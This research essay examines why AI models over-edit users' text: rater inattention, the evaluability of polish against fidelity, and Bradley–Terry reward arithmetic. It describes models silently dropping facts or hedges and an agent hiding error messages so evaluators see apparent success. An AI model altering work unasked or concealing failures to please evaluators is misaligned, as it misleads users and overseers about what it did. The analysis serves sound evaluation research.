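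A newer experiment by Staub, Wolf and Dillon (2026), *Agreement Errors Disrupt Eye Movements in Reading Only When They Are Detected*, found nearly the same for a different kind of mistake. It used sentences such as "The editor of the magazines are reviewing the articles before publication", where the verb should be "is". Readers accepted most of these sentences as correct, and their reading was clearly disrupted only when they rejected a sentence. When they accepted one, they slowed down very little, and the unexpectedness of the verb explained the whole delay.

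If the same is true of raters, someone who misses an omission doesn't hesitate, so nothing prompts them to look again. Telling raters to double-check anything that seems odd would do little good, because the omissions they miss don't seem odd to them.

The sentence experiments differ from the rating of edits in two ways, which have opposite effects on how often errors are noticed. "The" carries little meaning, and the same readers caught nine out of ten repeated nouns, so a rater checking against the original may well notice a missing sentence about failed pumps more often than these students noticed a missing "the". But every faulty sentence in the experiment was ungrammatical, so a reader could have caught the error from the sentence alone, whereas nobody can catch the alteration in output C without the original. For a rater who doesn't consult the original, the *detection rate*, the share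 of unrequested alterations that a rater notices, would be close to zero for a clean deletion.

The 67.5% figure comes from single sentences read by people who knew a question about errors might follow, so it is not an estimate of how often people detect AI edits. Staub and colleagues think it may overstate how often people notice such errors in normal reading.

### Polish is easy to judge and fidelity is hard

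A rater can judge whether a sentence is smooth by reading it on its own, but judging its fidelity requires comparing it with the user's original. *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) describes a similar contrast between qualities that people can judge in isolation and qualities that mean little without a comparison.

In one of Hsee's experiments, 116 students said how much they would pay for a used music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the one with 20,000 entries. Students who saw only one tended to offer more for the one in good condition, although that difference was not statistically significant on its own. They could tell that a torn cover is a defect, but few knew whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so they relied on the condition of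 the cover.

Hsee then checked whether people's ratings of how well they could judge each attribute fit this account. In an experiment on hiring a programmer, one candidate had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 programs in an invented computer language. The other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. Students who saw only one candidate rated how well they could judge the grades at 3.7 on average, and the experience at 2.1, on a scale from 1 (no idea) to 4 (a clear idea). Those who saw the candidate with the better grades offered more than those who saw the other. Students who saw both candidates leaned towards the more experienced one.

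A further experiment, reported in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999), varied how much people knew about the quality that was hard to judge, in this case sound distortion. In it, 202 students put prices on two CD changers, machines that hold several discs. One held 5 discs and had a distortion rating of 0.003%, while the other held 20 discs and had a rating of 0.01%. All the students knew that less distortion means better sound. Half of the groups also learned that ratings on the market ranged from 0.002% (the best) to 0.012% (the worst).

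| What the students saw | Average price, 5 discs and better sound | Average price, 20 discs and worse sound |
|---|---|---|
| One machine, no market range | $212 | $256 |
| Both machines, no market range | $228 | $204 |
| One machine, with market range | $222 | $177 |
| Both machines, with market range | $222 | $186 |

Students who saw only one machine paid more for extra disc space when they weren't told the range of ratings. Once they knew the range, they could see that a rating of 0.01% was close to the worst available, and the price they would pay for the larger machine fell by $79. They then preferred the better-sounding machine whether they saw one machine or both.

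Fluency is easy to judge on its own, like the disc capacity or the torn cover, but fidelity, like the distortion rating, needs something to compare it with. A rater who sees only output B can tell that it is concise and professional, but not how far it departs from the engineer's note. This analogy gives a reason to expect polish to dominate the verdict when the original is missing or hard to consult. It doesn't establish how strong the effect is, because students pricing imaginary products are doing a very different task from paid raters reading text.

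These experiments also complicate the analogy. In all of them, students gave more weight to the quality that was hard to judge (dictionary entries, programming experience or sound quality) when they saw both options. By that logic, raters should pay more attention to fidelity when they compare two responses side by side than when they rate one alone.

Hsee's students, however, could see how many entries each dictionary had and compare 20,000 with 10,000 directly. Raters have no such figure for how faithful each output is to the original. They have to check each output against the original to work it out, and comparing the two outputs is a poor substitute. The original is the closest equivalent of the market range, because it gives raters a reference point for judging each output.

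### The rater did not write the original

A rater who compares B with the original and notices that the sentence about the two failures is missing still has to decide how much the omission matters. Two failures among 12 pumps could be alarming or normal for a first trial, and the colleague may already know about them. The rater has to guess because they don't have the engineer's knowledge of the situation.

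Hsee and colleagues point out that people can fully understand a fact and still be unable to say how good or bad it is. A traveler who learns that a hotel room costs $50 knows what a dollar is worth, but can't tell whether the price is high or low without knowing what other hotels in that country charge.

In one experiment, 294 students rated a foreign applicant's potential to succeed in college from 0 to 10, based on the applicant's score on an unfamiliar test. Some students knew only that higher scores were better, and they gave an average rating of 5.1 to an applicant with 1,100 points and 5.8 to one with 1,400. Other students learned that 1,100 was the worst score and 1,400 the best, and their average ratings were 3.0 and 8.3. The first group saw the same scores but did not know how good they were, so their ratings stayed near the middle of the scale.

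A rater who doesn't know the background will tend to treat serious and trivial changes alike. If a model changed "until Dana confirms the supplier" to "until we confirm the supplier", an outsider might think the edit harmless, but Dana may be the only person at the engineer's company who can approve a supplier. Similarly, a changed file format in code does damage only if another program reads the file, and a rater who sees only one function can't know whether any program does.

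Authors are probably the natural judges of how much a change to their text matters, but they may be worse than outsiders at noticing that something is missing. If readers unconsciously fill in what they expect to find, an author who knows exactly what the text should contain may fill in more. This is only a conjecture, because none of these experiments compared authors with outsiders. A diff would help an author more than it would help an outsider, because the author could tell at a glance which of the marked changes matter.

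### Does comparison itself distract raters?

A rater who saw one output at a time would also face many of these difficulties. Two studies from 2025 give conflicting evidence on whether pairing makes them worse.

Developers often use language models instead of human raters to judge other models' responses. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested four openly available models as judges, both by having them choose between two responses and by having them score each response from 1 to 7.

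In the main test, each judge first chose between pairs of answers to a public set of 80 questions. Another model then rewrote the losing answer in a more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering style, with instructions to leave the facts alone and keep any mistakes. The rewritten answer won about 35% of the time when judges compared the pair side by side, but overtook the other answer only 9% of the time when they scored each one separately. The results were almost the same for all three styles.

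A second test used 400 requests with formatting rules that a program could check, such as a fixed number of paragraphs. The judges were told to consider only those rules. When both responses followed all the rules, judges who scored each response separately gave them equal scores in 85–93% of cases. When the same judges were asked to choose between the two, they declared a tie in only 2–7% of cases, although ties were allowed. They tended to choose the response with the more striking style.

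The team also tested the models on pairs in which one response followed all three rules in a request and the other broke some of them but sounded more assertive. The two larger models became much less accurate in paired judgments, especially when the assertive response had broken only one or two rules, but their separate scores stayed about as accurate as before. Because those scores reflected the broken rules, the main result can't be explained by separate scores being too coarse to pick up anything, including irrelevant style.

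The response that breaks one rule with great confidence resembles output B, which corrects every error but drops two failures. In the experiment, the added assertiveness left the facts intact, but when a model edits the engineer's note by deleting "probably", the same deletion damages the note and makes it more assertive. A judge who prefers confident prose would then reward the alteration.

These results are only suggestive about human raters, because Tripathi and colleagues used none. Their four model judges date from 2024. They excluded OpenAI's models as judges, partly because those models had written or modified the responses and partly because the order of the two responses strongly influenced their judgments. The requests were also for new text, so there was no original to preserve.

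### Translators who checked against the source

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, compared single and paired ratings by human raters, and paired ratings performed well. Translation is a useful parallel to editing because each output should be faithful to a source text, and a translation that reads beautifully can still leave out a sentence.

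Eighteen professional translators, all used to this kind of work, judged machine translations of news articles from Chinese to English or from English to German. They worked in three ways:

- In single marking, a translator saw one translation, marked each error in it and gave the error a category and a severity. The categories included omissions and additions.
- In paired marking, the translator did the same with two translations of the same text side by side.
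- In paired ranking, the translator marked nothing and chose an answer on a five-point scale, from one translation being much better, through about the same, to the other being much better.

The same three translators judged each translation in all three ways, so differences between the methods don't come from differences between people. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. To measure consistency, the team checked whether a translator who marked an error in wording shared by both translations marked it in both.

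| | Single marking | Paired marking | Paired ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, English to German | 0.2345 | 0.3594 | 0.2402 |
| Agreement, Chinese to English | 0.2178 | 0.2510 | 0.2380 |
| Shared errors marked in both, English to German | 45.07% | 78.7% | No marks |
| Shared errors marked in both, Chinese to English | 26.78% | 67.50% | No marks |

Translators who saw one translation at a time were inconsistent. In the Chinese-to-English task, they marked the same words in both translations only about a quarter of the time, so one system could lose points for an error that another made without penalty. Showing the translations side by side raised the share to two-thirds. For English to German, it also raised agreement by about half, to an alpha of 0.36, which is still low.

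Paired ranking brought almost none of this benefit. The translators saw two translations together, as in paired marking, but for English to German they agreed barely more than with single marking. Song and colleagues suggest that ranking is harder than it looks because translators have to weigh accuracy, style and everything else at once in their heads. Longer passages may make this worse. Agreement on English-to-German rankings fell from 0.31 for the shortest third of the passages to 0.16 for the longest, while with paired marking it fell only from 0.36 to 0.28. The Chinese-to-English results don't show the same advantage for marking in long passages. Ranking does cost about a third less than single marking.

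The gains from pairing may be smaller than they appear. The team collected the single markings in 2023, for another purpose, and the paired ones in 2024, when the translators had more experience. For Chinese to English, the translators' consistency also rose from 26.77% to 46.90% on translations they had never seen side by side, about half the improvement for translations shown together. Song and colleagues propose that seeing pairs may have sharpened the translators' standards in general, but an extra year of practice could have had the same effect.

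The 67.50% consistency figure also doesn't mean that translators found two-thirds of the shared errors, because an error that a translator overlooked in both translations never entered the calculation. Some evidence suggests that pairing helped them find more. When the team reviewed 50 passages from one Chinese-to-English system, many of the accuracy errors marked in the paired condition had gone unmarked in the single one. However, they had picked the system with the largest increase in accuracy errors, and the English-to-German results show no comparable rise.

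Pairing made ties more common among the translators, whereas it had made them rarer among the language models. The translators called 16–19% of pairs about equal when ranking, but when they marked errors in each translation separately, the two scores were equal in only about 7% of cases. Much of the contrast with the models comes from the scoring, since totals built from many marked errors seldom match and seven-point scores often do. Still, people may not share the models' reluctance to declare a tie.

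### Pairing and the missing original

The two studies are compatible if the rater's task matters as well as the number of outputs on the screen. Tripathi and colleagues asked only for a verdict, and irrelevant style strongly influenced it. Song and colleagues saw their clearest gains when translators had to find and mark specific errors. The extra translation helped them search because a difference between two versions showed them where to look in the source.

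No one has shown that the same holds for edits of a user's own text. The translators were professionals, and they had to consult the source because a translation can't be checked without it. A rater of edits can easily read two finished English notes and forget about the original. But edits should be easier to check if the changes are marked, because a good proofread leaves most words as they were, while almost every word of a translation differs from the source. The rater would then have far fewer places to inspect. Grammar correction offers a closer test than translation, and researchers in that field have compared two ways of judging the same systems.

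The choice between B and C shows how the number of outputs and the use of the original work separately. Both notes have lost the sentence about the failed pumps. What can happen to that loss under each kind of rating follows from the design of the task:

| Rating task | Without checking the original | After checking the original |
|---|---|---|
| Score one output at a time | Both notes can score well because nothing seems to be missing | The rater can lower both scores |
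| Choose the better of two | The rater compares wording and length | The rater may notice the loss, but the choice can't express it |
| Mark errors in two outputs | The rater has nothing to mark | The rater can mark the loss in both notes |

A rater who checks the original can notice the loss, whether they see one output or two. To record it, they need to score or mark each output, because a choice between two shows only which one they preferred. An option to reject both outputs, like the one Raheja and colleagues gave their experts, recovers some of the missing information, but not what was wrong with them.

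Scoring each response on its own instead of in pairs would therefore not be enough. It might make raters less susceptible to a confident tone, if people behave like the models that Tripathi and colleagues tested. But a rater who scored B without looking at the engineer's note would see a concise, grammatical message about a valve that reduces leaks, and would have no reason to mark it down.

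## What does a reward model learn when alterations go unnoticed?

When a rater misses an alteration, the choice still goes into the training data, and the reward model learns from it as if the rater had weighed everything in both outputs. The harm depends mainly on how often raters notice the alteration and how many of the model's outputs contain it. Simple algebra shows how these two factors interact, but the evidence that the same process causes over-editing in real models is weaker.

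### How choices become scores

Most reward models rest on the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula from 1952 that links the quality of two options to the chance that a person prefers one of them. If output X has reward r(X) and output Y has reward r(Y), then

> P(rater prefers X to Y) = σ(r(X) − r(Y)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two outputs with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If one output's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, its chance is 95%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. If raters prefer X to Y 73% of the time, the two rewards should end up about 1 apart.

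Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so adding 10 to the score of every output for a request changes none of the predictions. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates an earlier proof that even unlimited comparisons determine rewards only up to such a constant. This is usually harmless, because training depends only on which outputs are better and by how much. But if every output for a request has the same fault, the penalty for that fault is also a constant, and comparisons can't reveal it.

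### A loss that both outputs share

Outputs B and C of the pump note have both lost "probably" and the sentence on the two failures. Suppose that the reward of an output is the value of its polish minus the cost of any damage, and call the cost of the shared losses L. Then

> r(B) − r(C) = (polish of B − L) − (polish of C − L) = polish of B − polish of C

Suppose unrequested changes reduce the value of responses B and C by the same amount, L, and B's polish is worth 0.6 more than C's. B then wins σ(0.6) = 64.6% of the comparisons, where σ is the logistic function, whether L is 0 or 100. This holds even if the rater notices the losses, because L is subtracted from both scores and cancels.

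The reward model can still learn about the losses from other comparisons, in which one output keeps the failures and the other drops them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) call such comparisons *mixed pairs* in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, which studies a model's tendency to endorse a user's false belief. They show that only mixed pairs, with one agreeing and one correcting response, can shift the scores of agreeing responses relative to correcting ones. The same reasoning applies to edits with and without unrequested changes.

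### A loss in only one output

Suppose the rater compares B with output A, the faithful proofread. In this example, with invented numbers, B's polish is worth +0.6 to a rater and its alterations do 1.5 of harm to the engineer, so B is actually worse than A by 0.9. For simplicity, the alterations count as one change that a rater either notices or misses.

A rater who misses it sees only the polish and prefers B 64.6% of the time. A rater who notices it prefers B σ(0.6 − 1.5) = 28.9% of the time. If d is the detection rate, the overall share is

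> P(B beats A) = (1 − d) × 0.646 + d × 0.289

With a detection rate of 0.2, B wins 57.4% of the comparisons. The score difference that best fits this result is ln(0.574 / 0.426), or +0.30. The reward model therefore scores the altered note 0.30 above the faithful one, although the altered note is 0.90 worse.

The break-even point is the detection rate at which B wins exactly half the time:

> d = (0.646 − 0.5) / (0.646 − 0.289) ≈ 0.41

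| Detection rate | B beats A | Fitted reward of B minus that of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.6% | +0.60 |
| 0.2 | 57.4% | +0.30 |
| 0.41 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 46.7% | −0.13 |
| 0.8 | 36.0% | −0.57 |
| 1 | 28.9% | −0.90 |

Getting past the break-even point only partly fixes the problem. If raters notice the alteration half the time, the reward model scores the right note higher, but by 0.13 instead of 0.90, so a slightly larger difference in polish could reverse the ranking.

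The threshold of 0.41 depends on the invented values. If B's polish were worth only 0.2, raters would need to notice about 15% of the alterations. If it is worth 0.6, they need to notice at least 23%, even when an alteration is so serious that everyone who notices it rejects B. A disastrous change that raters rarely notice can therefore earn a higher score than leaving the text alone.

The extra reward in this example comes from the polish. If A and B were equally polished and raters noticed the alteration 20% of the time, B would win 43.6% of the comparisons, and the fitted penalty would be 0.26 instead of 1.5. Inattention alone therefore makes the penalty too small, and the altered text scores higher only if it also has something that raters like. If the data contain enough edits that are both polished and faithful, the reward model could learn to distinguish polish from faithfulness, since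 it receives the original along with the outputs. That is harder when the alteration itself makes the text seem more polished, as deleting "probably" does for a rater who likes confident prose.

Lang and colleagues analyze a more general version of this problem. In one example, an AI agent tries to install software and fails. The agent can hide the error messages, and an evaluator who sees only the output may prefer a log without errors because it suggests success. The team proves that if evaluators judge by what they can see, standard RLHF rewards whatever looks good to them, even when the actual result is worse. A rater who never reads the engineer's note is in much the same position when judging what a response says about the failed pumps, except that the rater could have checked the original, while the evaluator had no access to the hidden messages.

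### When the alteration is a habit

Suppose a model alters the text in a certain way in a share p of its outputs, and a company compares two independent outputs for each request. Both contain the alteration with probability p², and neither does with probability (1 − p)². The rest are mixed pairs:

> share of mixed pairs = 2p(1 − p)

A reward model can learn about an alteration only from mixed pairs, where one output contains it and the other doesn't, and these become rarer as the alteration spreads beyond half of outputs. If half the outputs contain it, half the pairs are mixed. If 90% contain it, only 18% of pairs are mixed, and in 81% both outputs have it. Out of 10,000 comparisons, that makes 1,800 mixed pairs, and with a detection rate of 0.2, raters would notice the alteration in about 360 of them. If 99% of outputs contain it, only 198 pairs are mixed, and raters would notice it in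 about 40.

When few pairs contain one response with the alteration and one without it, the reward estimate is noisier, and a reward model trained on a limited number of comparisons may never learn that the alteration matters. The shortage doesn't bias the estimate by itself, so a company with enough data could still estimate the reward accurately.

Comparing responses from two different models can help. If one model makes the alteration in 90% of its outputs and the other in 20%, then exactly one response contains it in 74% of the pairs. The advantage shrinks when the models have similar habits, like the three that Abdulhai and colleagues tested on student essays.

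### How training spreads the habit

When engineers train the language model against the fitted reward, they usually want it to score highly while staying close to the model they started with. Shapira and colleagues use the ideal solution to this trade-off, which multiplies the starting model's probability for each output by e^(β × reward) and rescales the results to sum to 1. β sets how strongly training favors high scores.

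If all altered outputs have one fitted reward and all unaltered outputs have another, training multiplies the odds of an alteration by e^(β × gap), where the gap is the altered reward minus the unaltered one. With β = 5 and the gap of +0.30 from the example, a model that alters 20% of its outputs (odds of 0.25) would move to odds of 0.25 × e^1.5 = 1.12, or 53% of outputs. If raters had noticed every alteration, the gap would have been −0.90 and the share would have fallen to 0.3%. A second round with the gap still at +0.30 would raise the share from 53% to 83%, leaving fewer pairs of one altered and one unaltered output that could be used to correct the reward model.

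The size of the shift also depends on p(1 − p), so a given reward gap changes a habit's frequency least when the habit is very rare or nearly universal. Even with a corrected reward model, training may be slow to remove an alteration that appears in almost every output, because there are few unaltered outputs to reinforce.

Shapira and colleagues tested this part of the mechanism on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had a language model answer each question several times and kept only the answer with the highest reward. As they increased the number of attempts, agreement became more common on the questions where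 it had the higher average score and less common on the others. The experiment didn't involve edits, but their derivation covers any behavior that a response either shows or doesn't.

My example's arithmetic needs simplifying assumptions, and each may fail in practice.

The arithmetic treats the two outputs as independent samples with the same probability p of containing the alteration, but some requests invite more alteration than others. If a model always makes the alteration on half of the requests and makes it 80% of the time on the rest, the average is still 90%, but only 16% of pairs have exactly one altered output, instead of 18%. The arithmetic also adds the effects of polish and damage as if they didn't interact, although a missing failure report may do more harm in a confident note than in a tentative one.

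The assumption of a constant detection rate is probably the least realistic. A rater comparing A with B is likely to notice that only one mentions failed pumps, but may miss that a "probably" has been removed. If detection rates differ like this, training should reduce the alterations that raters usually notice and make the ones they usually miss more common. A model could then appear to improve while its remaining alterations became harder to find.

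### Evidence from raters and reward models

The pump example assumes that raters miss many alterations and like some of the qualities that come with them. Some evidence supports both assumptions, but none of it comes from edits to a user's own text.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had crowdworkers check AI-written summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers for specific errors. One error, "inconsistency", meant misrepresenting or changing information from the request, which is close to changing a text's meaning. The workers saw two outputs at a time but judged each one separately. The team had used hidden instructions to make some outputs cautious and others assertive. The researchers also checked a subset themselves.

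| Style of output | Crowdworkers found inconsistency in | Researchers found inconsistency in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No special instruction | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The crowdworkers reported a third as many inconsistencies as the researchers did in the ordinary outputs, and about one-seventh as many in the assertive ones. The table doesn't show whether both groups flagged the same outputs, so these ratios are not detection rates. The researchers checked only 300 outputs across five styles, so each of their percentages is probably based on about ten errors. The crowdworkers had instructions to look for inconsistencies, and raters who only have to say which output is better have less reason to look for them.

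In a separate experiment, one group of workers marked errors and another gave each output an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, while inconsistency had only a small effect. Assertive outputs tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.68, though this may be because good answers sound more assertive. Workers preferred longer outputs until the text became repetitive. This preference would favor added material, such as needless checks in code, but it would count against B, which is shorter than A.

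*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined public collections of human preferences and found hedges such as "probably" in 4.47% of the texts that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. Emphatic expressions of certainty also did slightly worse than plain statements. Changing "probably reduces" to "reduces" turns a hedged statement into the plain form that raters liked best.

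A reward model trained on these collections showed the same order of preference. When it scored opening phrases as replies to questions about capital cities, plain phrases averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedges such as "I think it's" −1.86. Those gaps look large next to the raters' slight preferences, perhaps because the replies were fragments unlike the texts the model was trained on. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that the bias persists in newer reward models, whose accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty.

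Penalizing hedges can be reasonable when a model answers a question, since a hedged answer is less useful if the model has enough information to be definite. In an edit, a hedge in the original text expresses the user's doubt. A reward model that applies the same penalty to edits would score the engineer's note higher without "probably", even if no rater had ever compared edits of such a note.

### Before and after preference training

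No known study has measured over-editing in the same model before and after preference training, or isolated the effect of the rating format. Abdulhai and colleagues tested finished commercial models, so their results can't show which stage of training produced the changes. The closest comparisons are of wording habits in text that models wrote themselves.

*Relying on the Unreliable* compared hedging in three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. One had only learned to predict text, another had also gone through *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and the third had gone through RLHF. The first two used more hedges than expressions of certainty, while the RLHF model did the opposite. This suggests that the preference training in RLHF caused the shift, though OpenAI may have changed other things between versions. It is also the best available evidence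 that such training could make a model more inclined to delete "probably" from a user's text, but the models were answering questions, not editing text that contained hedges.

*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compared the words two versions of Meta's small Llama 3.2 model used when continuing 9,853 medical abstracts from their first halves. One version had no preference training. The other had gone through *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the language model directly on chosen and rejected outputs without a separate reward model. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the first version's output and 51.4 times per million in the second's. The second version had also received instruction training and safety training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training.

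Juzek and Ward therefore tested whether people like such words. They recruited 400 people, mostly in African countries, to resemble the workforce that often rates AI outputs. Participants saw pairs of abstracts of about 100 words, written by the same model from the same keywords and matched for length. One abstract in each pair contained many of the words that had become more common after training, and the other contained few. After the researchers excluded careless participants, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 choices favored the abstract with more of those words.

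That result shows a real but weak preference, equivalent to a reward difference of about 0.10 in the Bradley–Terry model. With β at 5, training would multiply the odds of the favored kind of abstract by about 1.6, far less than the roughly 80-fold rise of "nuanced". The comparison is crude, since "nuanced" was the most extreme word on the list and had appeared only once or twice in the earlier model's text. But it suggests that either training optimized the reward much more strongly than in the pump example or something besides this preference contributed.

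The newest comparison, *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026), also suggests more than one cause. It traced the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y" through successive versions of five families of openly available models. The phrase became more common after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in all five families, and more common again after direct preference optimization (DPO) in the two that had a DPO version. In public preference data for those two families, the phrase appeared in 14.7% and 26.5% more of the chosen answers than of the rejected ones.

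The increase after SFT happened before the models had learned from any preference comparisons, so preferences can't be the whole explanation. Peng and colleagues describe their evidence as observational and say that only controlled retraining could establish the cause. The open models also used the phrase much less than the commercial models they tested, so the training stages visible in open models may not explain why the commercial models use it more.

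Peng and colleagues also had two recent language models judge answers with and without the rejected alternative. Both tended to prefer the answer that included it, by almost the same margin whether or not the context called for it. An evaluator like this rewards a style without checking whether it fits the context, and the same weakness lets an unfaithful edit win.

Other accounts blame human feedback with less direct evidence. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) calls RLHF "probably the decisive" source of a similar habit of emphatic correction, but acknowledges that this is an inference, because it did not compare models before and after alignment.

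### Other causes of over-editing

A model could over-edit even if raters noticed every alteration. One reason is that language models often return a complete new copy of the text, which they produce one token at a time, so they can introduce an error in any sentence. To use invented numbers, a model that reproduces each sentence correctly 99.9% of the time has an 18% chance of making at least one error in a 200-sentence report. This fits the finding by Laban and colleagues that damage increased with document length.

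Copying slips explain other findings less well. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, asking models to keep the original code reduced over-editing, even though the models still had to return the whole function. Random slips also wouldn't push different students' essays in the same direction, though slips toward more common wording could. Ordinary text prediction could produce that tendency.

Imitation is another likely cause. Much of the text that models learn from is finished, confident prose, and *Artificial Epanorthosis* points to copywriting, motivational posts and landing pages. SFT can add examples in which the edit is unfaithful. One of the training examples that Raheja and colleagues published removes the mention of forecasters from a sentence about hurricanes, so a model that imitates it perfectly learns to drop content. The rise that Peng and colleagues found after SFT fits this explanation.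 Noticing more alterations in side-by-side comparisons would not correct these examples.

Companies can also reward a coding model for passing tests. Every repair that passes gets the same reward, so a needless rewrite scores as well as a minimal fix. Adding extra checks to the code might also help it pass tests the model can't see, which would favor larger edits. Zhu and colleagues trained a small model on test results alone, and it still made bulky edits. But the model had already learned to follow instructions before this training, so the result shows only that such a reward can leave over-editing in place, and doesn't establish that the reward causes it.

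Zhu and colleagues also suggest that models make these changes because they misread the task. When asked to fix a function, a model may act as though the user wanted the most robust version of it and solve the whole problem again. Preference training could encourage this misreading, but so could training on examples of complete solutions or rewarding models for passing tests.

These causes can operate together, and how much each contributes probably differs between prose and code. Missed alterations are a more plausible cause in prose, where no test suite exists and raters' tastes have more influence. In code, rewards based on tests could produce much of the same behavior without any raters.

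Pairwise training doesn't have to favor over-editing. Zhu and colleagues also trained the same small model with DPO on pairs of working repairs. In each pair, a program chose the repair closer to the known smallest fix. On kinds of bugs absent from its training, this model made about half as much excess change as the one trained on test results alone. Human raters of a user's essay have no known correct answer to measure edits against, as the program did, but the experiment shows that a model can learn fidelity from choices between two outputs if whoever chooses can see what changed.

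## Do raters decide differently when they judge the edits?

A researcher could test whether a diff changes raters' choices by showing the same people the same pairs of edits twice, first as finished texts and later with the changes marked, and asking each time which is better. The nearest published comparison is in *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* (Kobayashi, Mita and Komachi, 2024). Three native English speakers judged the same corrections both as whole sentences and edit by edit, producing a dataset called SEEDA.

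### Two ways to judge a correction

The sentences came from 50 essays on genetic testing and social media by students in Singapore who were not native English speakers. The team collected 15 versions of the text: the students' uncorrected sentences, the output of 12 correction systems, and two versions corrected by humans. One human version contained *minimal edits*, which change only what is wrong, and the other contained *fluency edits*, which also rewrite for natural style. Each annotator judged 200 sets of up to five versions of a sentence.

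For the sentence-based judgments, the annotators read the context and ranked the versions from best to worst, with ties allowed. They decided for themselves what made a sentence good. This is much like side-by-side comparison, except with up to five outputs instead of two.

The edit-based judgments took two steps. An annotator first marked the errors in the student's sentence, using a list of 25 error types, and decided whether they would apply each edit to improve the sentence. A program had extracted these edits from each corrected version. The annotator then decided which of the marked errors each edit had fixed. Annotators never picked an overall winner. Instead, the team used these labels to score and rank the versions.

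The score, called F0.5, combines precision (P), the share of a version's edits that the annotator accepted, with recall (R), the share of the errors that it fixed:

> F0.5 = (1.25 × P × R) / (0.25 × P + R)

Precision counts for more than recall because a wrong correction usually does more harm than a missed one.

In the pump note, output A makes three edits, all of them needed, so it scores 1. Output B makes seven edits. It deletes "has", a comma, "probably" and the sentence on the failures, inserts "found that", and replaces "dont order more" and "untill". If an annotator rejects the three edits that strengthen the claim or hide the failures, B's precision is 4/7, its recall is 1 and its score is 0.625, so the faithful version, A, scores higher.

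But that result depends on the annotator rejecting those edits. An annotator who thought all seven changes improved the note would give B a score of 1, tied with A. The formula also gives every rejected edit the same weight. B would score 0.88 whether the annotator rejected only the deletion of the two failures or only the deletion of the comma.

### An output ranked both first and last

Kobayashi and colleagues give an example in which the two methods produced opposite results for one output. A student writing about a hereditary disease asked whether a patient should keep it secret or inform relatives, but made several errors. These are the changes that two systems made:

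| Student's words | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| "Do one" | "Should someone" | "Does someone" |
| "suffered" | No change | "suffers" |
| "a secret of infrom their relatives" | "a secret or inform their relatives" | "a secret from their relatives" |
| **Rank, edit by edit** | 1 (tied) | 1 (tied) |
| **Rank, as a whole sentence** | 1 | 5 (last) |

Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that a sentence can lack fluency or sound unnatural in context even if every edit in it is valid. But the second system's output has a more serious fault. The student asked whether to hide the disease or tell the family, and the output no longer mentions telling them.

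Each edit looks reasonable on its own. "Infrom" could be a misspelling of "from", which would make "of" a stray word. A rater has to read the whole sentence to see that the student meant "or inform". In this case, judging the edits separately let a change in meaning through, while ranking whole sentences put the damaged version last, though perhaps only because it read badly. If raters don't read the surrounding words, a marked change can mislead them as much as an unmarked one.

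### How far the rankings moved

The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On average, an annotator's edit-based and sentence-based judgments agreed at only 0.36. Annotators who judged some sets twice by the same method agreed with themselves at 0.71 for whole sentences and 0.61 for edits, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the low agreement between the two methods.

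When the team broke the rankings down into 5,347 pairs, 27% were ties in the edit-based judgments and 15% in the sentence-based ones. The low figure therefore partly reflects pairs that were tied under one method but not the other, and doesn't mean that annotators constantly reversed their preferences.

Most of the differences averaged out over many sentences, and the two rankings of the systems agreed at 0.83. The team gave each system an overall score using TrueSkill, an algorithm that estimates strength from the results of pairwise contests, and only the gaps between these scores are meaningful.

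| Version | Score from whole sentences | Score from edits |
|---|---|---|
| Human fluency edits | 0.992 | 0.679 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.743 | 0.583 |
| Human minimal edits | 0.067 | 0.078 |
| Uncorrected text | −0.992 | −0.797 |

Human fluency edits ranked first and GPT-3.5 second under both methods. But the fluency edits' lead over the minimal edits shrank by 35%, from 0.925 to 0.601, and GPT-3.5's lead over the minimal edits by 25%.

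Part of this narrowing comes from extra ties, which pull all the scores together whether or not fluent rewrites are involved. The lead of minimal edits over uncorrected text also shrank, by 17%. Judging the edits therefore seems to have weakened the preference for fluent rewrites somewhat more than preferences in general, but raters still preferred the fluent rewrites.

Judging the edits might have had a larger effect if the annotators had been asked whether each edit was requested. Instead, they decided whether it improved the text, so changing "dont order more" to "hold further orders" could count as a success even though it goes beyond "Fix the spelling and grammar". The students' sentences also contained many errors, so a rewrite could improve them more than it could improve a competent writer's draft.

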